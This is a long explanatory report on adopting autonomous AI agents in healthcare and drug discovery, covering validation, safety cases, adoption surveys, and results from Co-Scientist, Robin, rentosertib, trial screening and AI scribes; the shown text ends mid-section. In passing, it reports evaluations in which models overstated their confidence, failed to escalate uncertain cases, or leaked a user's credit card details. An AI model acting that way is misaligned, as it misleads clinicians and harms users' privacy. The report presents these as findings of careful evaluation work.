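# Adopting autonomous AI in healthcare and drug development: uses, validation, oversight and safety assurance

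## What autonomous AI means in healthcare, and what assurance is

Autonomous AI in healthcare is software that pursues a clinical, administrative or research goal over many steps, while a person approves only some of the steps, or none. Hospitals use early versions to summarise records and schedule treatment. Research institutes and drug companies use them to analyse patient data and propose drug candidates. Examples include Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin. In Utah, a state pilot lets an AI system renew some prescriptions. Assurance is the evidence, argument and continuing checks that justify confidence that such a system is safe enough for its use.

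Autonomous AI systems are usually called *agents*. An agent pursues a goal by planning steps and using tools, such as databases, software or a hospital's order system. Its *autonomy* is how much it does without a person approving each step. The field has not settled on the meaning of either word. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people in the United States who build, install or use healthcare AI. It found no shared meaning of "agentic" and found that products sold as autonomous work under near-total human oversight. A buyer therefore learns little from the label and has to ask what the software can do and who approves its actions.

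### A risk score, a chatbot and an agent

Most of the AI that hospitals have used for years is predictive. TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR integrated predictive AI spikes* quotes a federal definition of predictive AI as using statistics and machine learning to "classify or produce a risk score for individuals". For example, patients on metformin, a diabetes drug that leaves the body through the kidneys, need a kidney blood test at least once a year. A predictive model might estimate that one of these patients has an 18% chance of kidney decline in the coming year. The model only produces the estimate, and a clinician decides what to do about it. A chatbot, which writes text in reply to a question, could explain how often the test is due and why, but it can't access patients' records unless someone connects it to them.

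Suppose a manager asks an agent to find every adult on metformin who has had no kidney test for twelve months, and to draft a test order for each. The agent first makes a plan that splits the goal into finding the patients, finding their last tests, comparing dates and writing orders. It then retrieves medication lists and laboratory results from the record system, runs a short program to compare the dates, and calls the order system to create the drafts. It produces a list of 112 patients and 112 draft orders for a pharmacist to sign. The agent's *trajectory* is the full record of what it planned, retrieved, calculated, called and handed on.

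Research agents run longer chains of the same kind. One example comes from *VITAL*, a validation framework from staff at AstraZeneca, NVIDIA, the trial-services company IQVIA and the University of California, Irvine (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026). The agent answers questions about how common a disease is and how doctors treat it. A planner splits up the question, one component defines which patients to include, and a statistics component runs fixed analytical tools on an approved database. A last component writes the report, with a notebook that anyone can use to rerun the analysis. People approve the question, the patient definition, the analysis plan and the final report.

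Software can sometimes do far more than its workflow calls for. If the metformin agent's login also lets it sign orders, only an instruction keeps it from ordering a test it was meant only to draft. Burugupalli and colleagues use the term *effective autonomy* for what a system could do with its tools and permissions if a safeguard failed, and they use this as the starting point for their ladder of risk.

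### How a drug reaches patients, and who decides

A new drug usually begins with a target, most often a protein whose activity seems to drive a disease. Researchers look for a molecule that changes the target's behaviour, adjust it until it is potent and stable enough to use, and test it in cells and animals. Drug repurposing (finding a new medical use for an existing drug) can skip much of this. Researchers then test the drug in people in three phases, and the company applies for approval from a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

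Most drug candidates that enter clinical trials are never approved. In *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors*, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the US industry's trade association, counted programmes from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 52% moved from Phase 1 to Phase 2, 28.9% from Phase 2 to Phase 3, and 57.8% from Phase 3 to an application, and regulators approved 90.6% of applications. Multiplying these rates gives a 7.9% chance that a candidate entering Phase 1 is approved.

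| Stage | Main question | Who decides | Drugs left, of 100 entering Phase 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, molecule, laboratory tests | Is there something worth trying in people? | Researchers choose; company managers fund | Before the count |
| Phase 1, usually tens of people | Is it tolerable, and at what dose? | Regulator and ethics committee clear the trial; trial doctors enrol and watch patients | 100 |
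| Phase 2, up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | The company, on its researchers' analysis | 52 |
| Phase 3, hundreds to thousands | Does it beat a placebo or the usual treatment? | The company, with regulators' advice on design | 15 |
| Application | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | Regulator | 9 |
| Approval and use | Which patients should get it? | Hospitals and insurers list it; clinicians prescribe | 8 |

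The estimated overall success rate depends on the method. Wong, Siah and Lo (2019), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, traced programmes over an earlier period and estimated 13.8%. In the trade association's count, candidates are most likely to fail at Phase 2, the first real test of whether changing the target helps patients. An agent that proposes more molecules gives developers more candidates to test, but only those candidates' later progress through trials can show whether their quality has improved.

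Agents can take part in any of these decisions, or in ordinary care, where the division of labour is simpler. Clinicians diagnose, order and prescribe. Administrators choose which software to buy, which records it can open and how many staff check its work. Researchers decide which data to use to answer a question and which analysis is sound. The harm from an error depends heavily on where the agent is used. A poor ranking of molecules wastes months of laboratory work, and the next experiment will probably reveal the mistake, but a wrong prescription renewal can reach a patient the same day.

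### From verification to a safety case

The metformin agent is simple enough to illustrate the main terms of assurance. An agent's *context of use* is a written statement of its purpose, its users, the patients or data it is used on, and the decisions it influences. This agent drafts kidney-test orders for adults on metformin at one clinic, and a pharmacist signs each order. The statement does not cover children, hospital inpatients or changes of dose.

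*Verification* means checking whether the engineers built the system as intended. Here, they check that the agent searches medication lists for "metformin", counts twelve months correctly and cannot sign an order. *Validation* means showing by evidence that a system performs acceptably for its context of use. Suppose the agent passes verification, and the clinic then validates it by having a second pharmacist read all the records by hand. That pharmacist finds 140 overdue patients, but the agent found 112. The other 28 take a tablet that combines metformin with another diabetes drug, and the search missed them because the clinic's system lists the tablet under a brand name. The agent met its specification but missed one overdue patient in five. The pharmacist who signs the drafts would have had no way to notice, because all 112 orders were correct.

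Repairing the search and repeating the test would restore the validation for now. Assurance also covers the period afterwards, through a monthly sample of records reviewed by a named person and a rule for which software changes require a new test.

A *safety case* puts all of this into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power, railways and offshore oil have long written them. The clinic's top claim might be that the agent is acceptably safe for drafting kidney-test orders there, and it could rest on a few smaller claims:

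- The agent finds at least 95% of overdue patients; the repeated hand count is the evidence.
- It cannot sign an order, which a test of its permissions shows.
- A patient whom it misses still gets the clinic's older annual reminder.

Writing out the argument shows that the last claim is the weak one. If the clinic turns off the old reminders to save money after adopting the agent, the argument fails even though the software has not changed.

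### Why an examination score is not validation

General-purpose models in late 2026 can write and run programs, search large collections of documents and work through long technical tasks. Medical examinations are no longer difficult for them. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite near-perfect accuracy on MedQA, a standard set of questions modelled on medical licensing examinations.

An exam question includes every fact needed to reach one answer. Hospital work also involves finding facts scattered across a record, dealing with missing ones, and producing an order or a message that someone acts on. The model behind the metformin agent could answer any question about kidney monitoring and still mishandle the brand names one clinic uses.

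The research that Aránguiz Dias and colleagues review supports this. When researchers removed familiar patterns from medical questions, models' scores dropped significantly. On MedHELM, a benchmark of routine clinical tasks, models did well at writing notes but struggled with administrative workflows. In tests built on clinicians' judgement, high-scoring models often overstated their confidence or failed to escalate uncertain cases to a person. The tested models are older than those hospitals can buy at the end of 2026, and the gaps have probably narrowed. Models would still need testing on the actual task even if the gaps had closed, because no general benchmark includes a particular hospital's records, staff and permissions.

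Scores can also fail to distinguish the most important failures from others. One benchmark for web agents gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details during the task. A meta-analysis in the same review found that 83% of agent evaluations measured technical correctness, 53% assessed safety and governance, and 5% tracked behaviour over time.

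### How far agents have spread

Predictive models are common in US hospitals. ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health information technology, found that 71% of hospitals used them inside the electronic health record in 2024. That year, 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI, which writes text, according to a study in TechTarget's *Survey*, and it has since become common. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports that, of 120 US health systems, 75% used at least one AI application and 68% used AI for clinical notes. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* found that 72% of physicians had at least one use of AI in their practice. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

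Published figures for the adoption of AI agents in healthcare range from almost zero to 61%, mostly because the surveys asked different people different questions. Pennic (2025), in *KLAS Report*, gives the lowest figure. The research firm KLAS interviewed more than 3,000 people, of whom 17 mentioned agentic AI, and only one organisation was using it. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness* surveyed US health-system executives and found that 43% were piloting or testing agents and 3% had them in live workflows. The consultancy McKinsey found that 19% had agents in place in late 2025, but its respondents included insurers and technology firms, and the technology firms were ahead. A Deloitte survey in Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reached 61% by counting everyone who was "building agentic AI initiatives", and half of its 100 respondents worked for health insurers. Microsoft's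 3% looks like the most useful estimate of how many hospitals had agents in daily work at the start of 2026, since Microsoft sells agents and had little reason to understate the figure.

The share has probably risen since. Ross (2026), in *AI agents are rapidly spreading in health care, but validation is lacking*, described a wave of launches in March from Oracle, Amazon, Google and Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records. Epic said that 85% of its customers use its AI, but that figure covers all its AI products, not just agents. By July, HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) had described agents in use at two health systems. At Advocate Health, they summarise records for pharmacists verifying medication orders, and handle parts of infusion scheduling and messages to patients. ECU Health in North Carolina uses one to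 brief nurses who arrange transfers. ECU says it saves about 20 hours of chart review a week, roughly half a full-time post, and has produced no hallucinations (invented content), though that count would exclude any that nobody noticed.

Most of this is summarising and scheduling, and a professional reads the result. Suppliers aim to go further. In *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*, Diaz (2026) reported in October that Epic was exploring agents for routine appointments.

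### Why agents are hard to assure

Hospitals already know how to test software that gives the same output for the same input. A language model picks its words partly at random, and in an agent those words determine the next step, so the same request can take different paths each time it is run. Suppose the metformin agent overlooks the combination tablets on one run in twenty. The chance that ten test runs would all miss this fault is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

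Tasks with more steps are more likely to go wrong. If each step is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and nothing catches them, a twenty-step task finishes without error 82% of the time. Real systems have checks that catch some errors, but an error in one step can also cause errors in later ones. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite a study of multi-agent medical systems in which components that rarely hallucinated alone did so at rates approaching 14% once joined in a pipeline.

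Errors made by autonomous AI are seldom obvious. Burugupalli and colleagues give the example of an agent that ranks hospitals as trial sites. One component correctly extracts the trial's requirements and another correctly retrieves each hospital's past enrolment, but the hand-off between them omits which hospitals currently have capacity. The resulting ranking is clearly presented and cites real data, but it is misleading. Because a reviewer who sees only the final list would find nothing wrong with it, Burugupalli and colleagues want validation to cover the agent's trajectory, or sequence of steps, as well as its output.

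A system may change within months of passing a test. Landi (October 21, 2026) reported in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* that Epic's agents, including those that hospitals build for themselves, can now retrieve information and perform tasks in other companies' applications. An agent that a hospital tested inside its own record system can work outside it once someone makes such a connection. Hospitals also change their agents. ECU Health made a sensible fix to its discharge-planning agent just after launch, rewriting its instructions because staff found the summaries too long.

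Some hospitals respond by adopting AI slowly. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, is holding back 50 of Epic's AI features and plans to introduce them gradually under clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*). Many others lack a dedicated place to test AI tools. For UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), the Pittsburgh hospital group and KLAS surveyed just over two dozen health-system leaders. Of these, 92% said they evaluate outside AI tools before use, with methods ranging from formal protocols to informal trials, but only 44% had a dedicated data platform or environment for doing so.

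## Choosing uses in drug discovery and clinical trials

A drug company or research institute can use an agent at any stage from the first idea about a disease to the last patient visit of a Phase 3 trial. It can choose a stage by considering whether the work is held up by a lack of good ideas or by the time patients take to get better or worse, and how quickly and cheaply someone would discover the agent's mistakes. Early research looks promising on both counts, because nobody has tried most approved drugs on most diseases and a laboratory can test a drug on cells within days or weeks. A trial in a slow disease takes a year or more, even if someone thought of the drug quickly.

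### Finding ideas: Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist produces hypotheses in bulk, such as which protein to target or which old drug might treat a new disease, and tries to pick out the good ones. A scientist types in a goal and any constraints, and a set of agents built on Google's Gemini model works on it in a loop, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe:

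1. A Generation agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates among experts.
2. A Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It splits each hypothesis into its assumptions, checks them against published work and filters out ideas that are flawed or already known.
3. A Ranking agent pits hypotheses against each other in a tournament and decides which of each pair is better.
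4. An Evolution agent rewrites the leading hypotheses, by combining or simplifying them, and the new versions enter the tournament.
5. A Meta-review agent collects the faults that keep coming up and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Each hypothesis starts at 1,200 points and gains more for beating a highly rated opponent than a weak one. On the standard chess scale, a hypothesis at 1,400 should beat one at 1,200 about 76% of the time. A language model decides each match, so the rating measures how convincing the model judges an idea to be. The rating helps a scientist decide what to read first, but it isn't evidence that the idea is true.

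Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's ratings kept rising the longer it ran. When human experts ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 goals, Co-Scientist came out best, but its average rank of 2.36 (1 is the top rank) was only slightly better than the 2.5 that four equally good systems would each average. Gottweis and colleagues say the comparison is too small for reliable conclusions.

### Co-Scientist's leukaemia and liver experiments

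The laboratory results are more informative. Google's team gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and asked which might treat any of 34 cancers. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked candidates to test on cell lines (cancer cells grown in laboratory dishes). Three of the five inhibited the cells: binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin.

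Three hits out of five is hard to judge because the experiment did not include drugs that oncologists had chosen without the AI, or drugs picked at random, and the oncologists favoured candidates that already had some laboratory evidence behind them. Two of the hits also show that a cell test cannot establish whether a drug will be effective or safe in patients. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, worked at very low concentrations in three of the four leukaemia lines, yet an earlier Phase 2 trial had found limited benefit in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, which might work better, but only a trial could show that. Cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, has a bad safety record, although a known safety record is a common reason for repurposing old drugs. Its maker withdrew it in 2001 after deaths from muscle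 breakdown.

The team then set a harder task. Co-Scientist had to propose drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence in this leukaemia, and it got no hints from experts. Experts picked three from its ranked list, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. KIRA6 is a research compound rather than an approved medicine, so a company could not skip the early safety work. Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026) reports that it killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells. That is true of one leukaemia line out of four:

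| Cells | KIRA6 concentration with half the maximum effect (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a, leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1, leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6, control cells without leukaemia | 180 |
| HL-60, leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13, leukaemia | 1,750 |

For MOLM-13, the effective concentration is almost ten times the concentration that harms the control cells. The compound might suit a subtype of the disease that resembles KG-1a, as Gottweis and colleagues suggest, but most of these results would discourage a drug developer.

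The liver experiment did compare the AI with a human. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Co-Scientist how to treat liver scarring by changing how cells switch genes on and off. They took three targets from its proposals, and one of the scientists chose two more from the literature. They tested drugs against all five on organoids, tiny clumps of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. Drugs against two of the AI's three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. The drug against the third didn't work and was toxic, and neither of the scientist's targets worked.

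Two successes out of three against none out of two could be chance, because if two of the five targets work, someone who picks three blindly has a 30% chance of catching both. Testing one of the successful drugs, the cancer medicine vorinostat, was also not a new idea. *Histone Deacetylase (HDAC) Inhibitors as a Novel Therapeutic Option* describes a 2021 experiment in which vorinostat had already reduced the activity of scarring genes in human liver cells. Guan and colleagues also added each drug at the same moment as the chemical that causes scarring, so they tested whether the drugs prevent scars from forming, while most patients come to a doctor with existing scars.

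Cell and organoid tests have limits that better AI won't remove. They can't show whether a swallowed drug reaches the diseased tissue, how fast the body breaks it down, what it does to other organs, or which patients will respond. But they are a quick and fairly cheap way to reject bad ideas. In the leukaemia work, two of the five drugs in the first batch and two of the three in the second failed before anyone spent money on testing them in animals or patients.

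### Analysing results as well: Robin

Co-Scientist relied on people to analyse the laboratory data, whereas Robin, from the San Francisco non-profit FutureHouse, analyses the data itself and uses them to choose the next drugs to test. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked the system for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, which a language model then compared in pairs. The top-ranked proposal concerned a layer of cells at the back of the eye that clear away debris by swallowing it. Robin suggested looking for drugs that make these cells swallow more, read about 400 further papers and listed 30 existing drugs and compounds, which were also ranked by comparison in pairs.

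FutureHouse's scientists tested the top five candidates. Robin's data-analysis agent, Finch, found that Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased the swallowing. Robin then proposed a test of which genes the compound affects and a second batch of drugs. The scientists tested ten of those, and the best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan use for glaucoma. *Nature* published the work in May 2026. According to FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025, updated May 2026), the published version adds tests in cells taken from human tissue and a second candidate, KL001, which has not yet been given to people.

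The announcement calls the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven", which is a bit too strong. People chose the disease, decided how many candidates to test, ran every experiment and told Finch what kind of analysis to do, with prompts that needed a lot of work from specialists. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of the eye's light-sensing cells, which they normally clear away, but the team used fluorescent beads instead because it had them available. That was a reasonable shortcut, but it makes the result less relevant to the disease.

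Finch also overestimated a drug's effect. In the 2025 preprint, it calculated that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, more than four times the 1.75-fold increase that a human analysis of the same data found. *Put the Lab in the Loop* reports that the AI's figure in the *Nature* version was 1.89-fold, close to the human one. Reanalysing the data to catch such errors costs far less than another experiment, so an organisation should budget for it from the start.

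Robin's developers estimate that it cut the thinking in one discovery cycle from about 900 human hours to less than two, according to Clinical Laboratory International. The estimate excludes the laboratory work, which took as long as before.

Outside scientists have questioned how new the idea was. Tran reports in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that readers pointed to earlier work proposing ROCK blockers for macular degeneration. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording thought that anyone in the field would have seen the hypothesis as meaningful. FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed these drugs for the dry form. The cancer researcher Olivier Elemento wrote in a *Nature* commentary that the successful ideas from both Robin and Co-Scientist mostly recombine facts already in the literature. This matters less to a drug company than it might seem,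 because drug repurposing consists largely of noticing connections that others missed. A forgotten connection can still help patients, though it may be harder to patent.

Co-Scientist used Gemini 2.0, and Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Those models are now old, and systems built on the models of late 2026 probably propose better hypotheses and make fewer mistakes in analysis. But some AI suppliers restrict biological requests, so a laboratory should try its real questions on a model before building a workflow around it.

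Agents have also begun to do physical laboratory work. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes ChemAgents, a system that controlled equipment for six multistep chemistry tasks and a seventh in a new laboratory. The review warns that carrying out a prescribed experiment does not confirm that it made the intended product. Laboratories that automate experiments therefore still need to check the results separately.

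### Designing a molecule: rentosertib

If no existing drug acts on the chosen target, chemists have to design one. The best-studied case with AI is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs scar and stiffen for no known reason, and which often kills within a few years. One of Insilico's AI programs searched biological data and picked out TNIK, a protein that helps drive scarring. Another generated molecules to block it. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that the second program worked from the structure of part of the protein and produced molecules that would bond to a particular spot on its surface and fill a deep pocket next to it.

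Checking a designed molecule takes longer than checking an old drug, because chemists must first make it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico took about 18 months to get from finding the target, TNIK, to choosing a molecule for the final safety studies before human trials. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the usual time at three to five years. If so, Insilico saved between one and a half and three and a half years. However, this is a single programme timed by its own developers, and TNIK may have been a fairly easy target. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* describes TNIK as well characterised, with a stable shape that a drug can fit.

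After a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a Phase 2a trial in China. Doctors randomly assigned 71 patients to four groups of 17 or 18: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day, or placebo. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and patients kept taking their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety. At least one adverse event occurred in 83% of patients on the highest dose and 71% of those on placebo. AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the side effects that most often led patients to stop treatment.

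A secondary result, the change in forced vital capacity, drew attention. Forced vital capacity is the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, and it normally falls as this disease progresses. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) in the 60 mg group and fell by 20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6) in the placebo group. *TechBio 3.0* notes that the rise exceeds the smallest change thought to matter to patients, about 80 ml. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* adds that blood markers of scarring also fell, as they should if the drug works as intended.

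These are good signs, but they come from very few people. The difference between the two groups is about 119 ml, with a rough range, calculated from their confidence intervals, of −11 to +248 ml, which just includes zero. The 60 mg dose also had the best result of the three doses tested, and the best result among several small groups tends to overstate the real effect. AJMC reports that the quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, though coughing improved at 60 mg.

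In September 2026 Insilico began a Phase 3 trial that should give a much clearer answer. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports that about 320 patients will take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. The main measure, according to Respiratory Therapy, is the yearly rate of decline in forced vital capacity. AI shortened the search for this molecule, but each patient must still be treated for a year, so the trial could not finish before September 2027 even if every patient had joined on the first day.

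### How other AI drugs have done

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, reached a later stage of testing sooner. In December 2025 Takeda announced that the drug had met its main goals in two Phase 3 trials. Some people count it as the most advanced "AI-discovered" drug, and others object. Its original developer, Nimbus, designed it with Schrödinger's software, which calculates how tightly a molecule will bind mainly from the laws of physics, with machine learning in a supporting role. The target, an immune-system enzyme called TYK2, was well known before the project began. Zasocitinib is good evidence that computation helps chemists design molecules, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can find new targets and none about agents.

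Other candidates have failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics's drug for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early-stage trial. BenevolentAI's eczema drug failed to reduce symptoms in a Phase 2a trial in 2023. In 2025, Recursion dropped a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain because longer follow-up did not confirm the improvement suggested by earlier scans.

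Bilodeau reports that AI drugs have so far passed Phase 1 more often than traditional ones, but the advantage may not last in later trials. A plausible reason is that software is good at avoiding the chemical features that tend to cause trouble in Phase 1, while success in Phase 2 depends on the biology of the disease, which is much harder to predict. Jayatunga and colleagues counted AI-discovered drugs up to the end of 2023 and found that 80–90% had succeeded in Phase 1 and about 40% in Phase 2. The 40% is higher than the industry's 28.9%, but is based on only about ten drugs.

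### Recruiting patients and forecasting trials

Trials often run late because hospitals can't find enough suitable patients. To find them, staff have to read each patient's record and compare it with a long list of criteria, such as age, test results and other medicines. Language models are well suited to this work, and staff can check a proposed match in minutes.

There is randomised evidence that AI screening helps recruit patients for clinical trials. The Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham built a screening tool called RECTIFIER and tested it on 4,476 patients who might qualify for a heart failure trial. Staff screened half of them by hand and the other half with the tool's help. Over the same period, they found 458 eligible patients with the tool and 284 without it. In the AI group, 35 patients joined the trial, compared with 19 in the other group.

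The tool nearly doubled enrolment, but only about 8% of the eligible patients it helped to find had joined. The rest had not yet agreed, had declined, or had never been invited, and better reading of records won't fix that. A hospital should also check some of the patients that such a tool rejects, because staff who soon notice unsuitable patients on its list won't notice suitable ones it left out, just as the pharmacist could not see the patients the metformin agent had missed.

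Some companies also use AI to forecast trial results. An accurate forecast would let a company drop a drug that was going to fail before paying for the trial. But forecasts can easily look more accurate than they are. If a developer tests its model on old trials, the model's training data may already include the results. The developer may also publicise only the forecasts that came true. The fair test is to publish every forecast, with a date, before the results come out.

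A forecaster's accuracy should be compared with that of always predicting failure, which would be right 71% of the time because only 28.9% of drugs move on from Phase 2. Insilico has published forecasts for several Phase 2 trials in advance and reported that, for the trials that now have results, 79% of its forecasts were correct. If those trials succeeded about as often as average, that is only slightly better than always predicting failure. A company could reasonably use such a forecast to decide which drugs to examine more closely, but shouldn't use one to skip a trial.

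### Where AI saves the most time

These uses differ enormously in how long an organisation must wait to learn that the AI was wrong:

| Use | How to check the output | Rough wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matching patients to a trial | A staff member reads the record | Minutes |
| Analysing laboratory data | A scientist repeats the analysis | Hours to days |
| New use for an old drug | Test it on cells | Days to weeks |
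| New molecule | Make it, then test it in cells and animals | Months |
| Forecast of a trial's result | Wait for the trial | Months to years |
| Claim that a drug helps patients | Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials | Years |

An organisation new to agents should probably start near the top of the table, where it will see mistakes quickly, learn how often they happen and lose little from them. Early discovery work also involves fewer formalities, because it falls outside the FDA's framework for judging the credibility of AI models, which covers evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality.

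AI helps least where the delay comes from observing patients. A trial like rentosertib's, with 320 patients and a year of treatment, would take 35 months if hospitals recruited 16 patients a month: 20 months for recruitment, 12 to treat the last patient, and 3 to prepare and analyse the data. If AI doubled the speed of recruitment and cut data preparation and analysis to one month, the trial would take 23 months. More than half of that time would be the year of treatment, which finding the molecule sooner would not shorten.

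People who expect much faster trials argue that AI could change how trials are designed. AI might identify the patients most likely to respond. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect, so if the drug works 1.4 times as well in the chosen group, the trial needs about half as many patients. AI might also find an early sign, such as a change on a scan, that predicts how patients will be a year later. Both approaches could work, but a company that tests its drug in a narrow group learns little about everyone else, and researchers usually need long trials to show that an early sign predicts the later outcome.

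AI could make trials succeed more often even if each one takes as long as it does now. On the trade association's figures, about 13 drugs have to enter Phase 1 for each one that regulators approve. If better drug targets raised the Phase 2 success rate from 28.9% to 40%, and nothing else changed, that number would fall to about nine, and the industry would run fewer failed trials for each new medicine. Whether AI can do this depends on how AI-discovered drugs perform in Phase 2, which very few have reached so far.

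## Choosing uses in patient care and hospital administration

Hospitals can use AI to write, advise clinicians, talk to patients, and take actions such as booking appointments or sending bills. As in drug research, it matters how soon someone would notice a mistake. A hospital also has to decide whether it wants a tool to make care more accurate, save clinicians time, or bring care to people who have no clinician. The trials of 2025 and 2026 suggest that achieving one of these gains often doesn't bring the others.

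### Writing notes

An AI scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the note, which the clinician corrects and signs. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or no scribe. Over two months, Nabla reduced the time physicians spent in their notes by 9.5% compared with the group without a scribe (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The reduction with DAX was 1.7%, which could easily be chance. The confidence intervals for the two products overlap, so the trial doesn't show that Nabla is better than DAX.

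Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits. If Nabla's whole saving came from the 29.5% of visits in which physicians used it, it cut note time in those visits by about 32%. A hospital shouldn't expect the same cut across all its visits, because physicians probably chose to use a scribe where it would help most.

Both groups of scribe users also scored almost three points better on a burnout and working-conditions scale that runs from 10 to 50. DAX users improved as much as Nabla users, although DAX saved them little or no time. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than typing during a conversation. But the physicians knew whether they had a scribe, which can affect survey answers. Those who used one reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

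A second randomised trial, at the University of Wisconsin, gave an AI scribe to 66 practitioners in three waves of 22, with those still waiting serving as the comparison group. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports a meaningful fall in burnout scores. According to the medical news site Consultant360, exhaustion fell but professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. Afshar and Baumann (2026) disclose in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that the scribe's maker did not fund the trial.

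Clinicians don't seem to use much of the time AI scribes save to see more patients. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a non-randomised study of 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions. The 1,809 who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, or 80 fewer minutes per 40 scheduled hours. They gained only 0.49 extra visits a week, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* adds that the extra visits brought in $167 a month per clinician, and that time spent in the record outside working hours did not change significantly.

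In a small Singapore study, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026), observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians. With a scribe, documentation fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient and the share of the consultation spent in eye contact rose from 70% to 77%, but consultations were not significantly shorter. This suggests that clinicians gave some of the time they saved to their patients. The extra attention is worth having, but the clinic could not see more patients.

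AI scribes can also create work for other people. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) reports a modest saving in writing time, but the longer notes give the next clinician who opens the record more to read. A hospital that measures only writing time will miss the extra reading time.

### Advising clinicians: AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma treat most patients. Its AI Consult tool, built into the record system, checks what the officer types and comments on the diagnosis and treatment, with a red alert for the most serious concerns. The officer can ignore its advice.

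Penda first compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. This was encouraging, but a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better in the records than it was.

A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics were assigned to work with or without the tool, and 9,691 patients were enrolled. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

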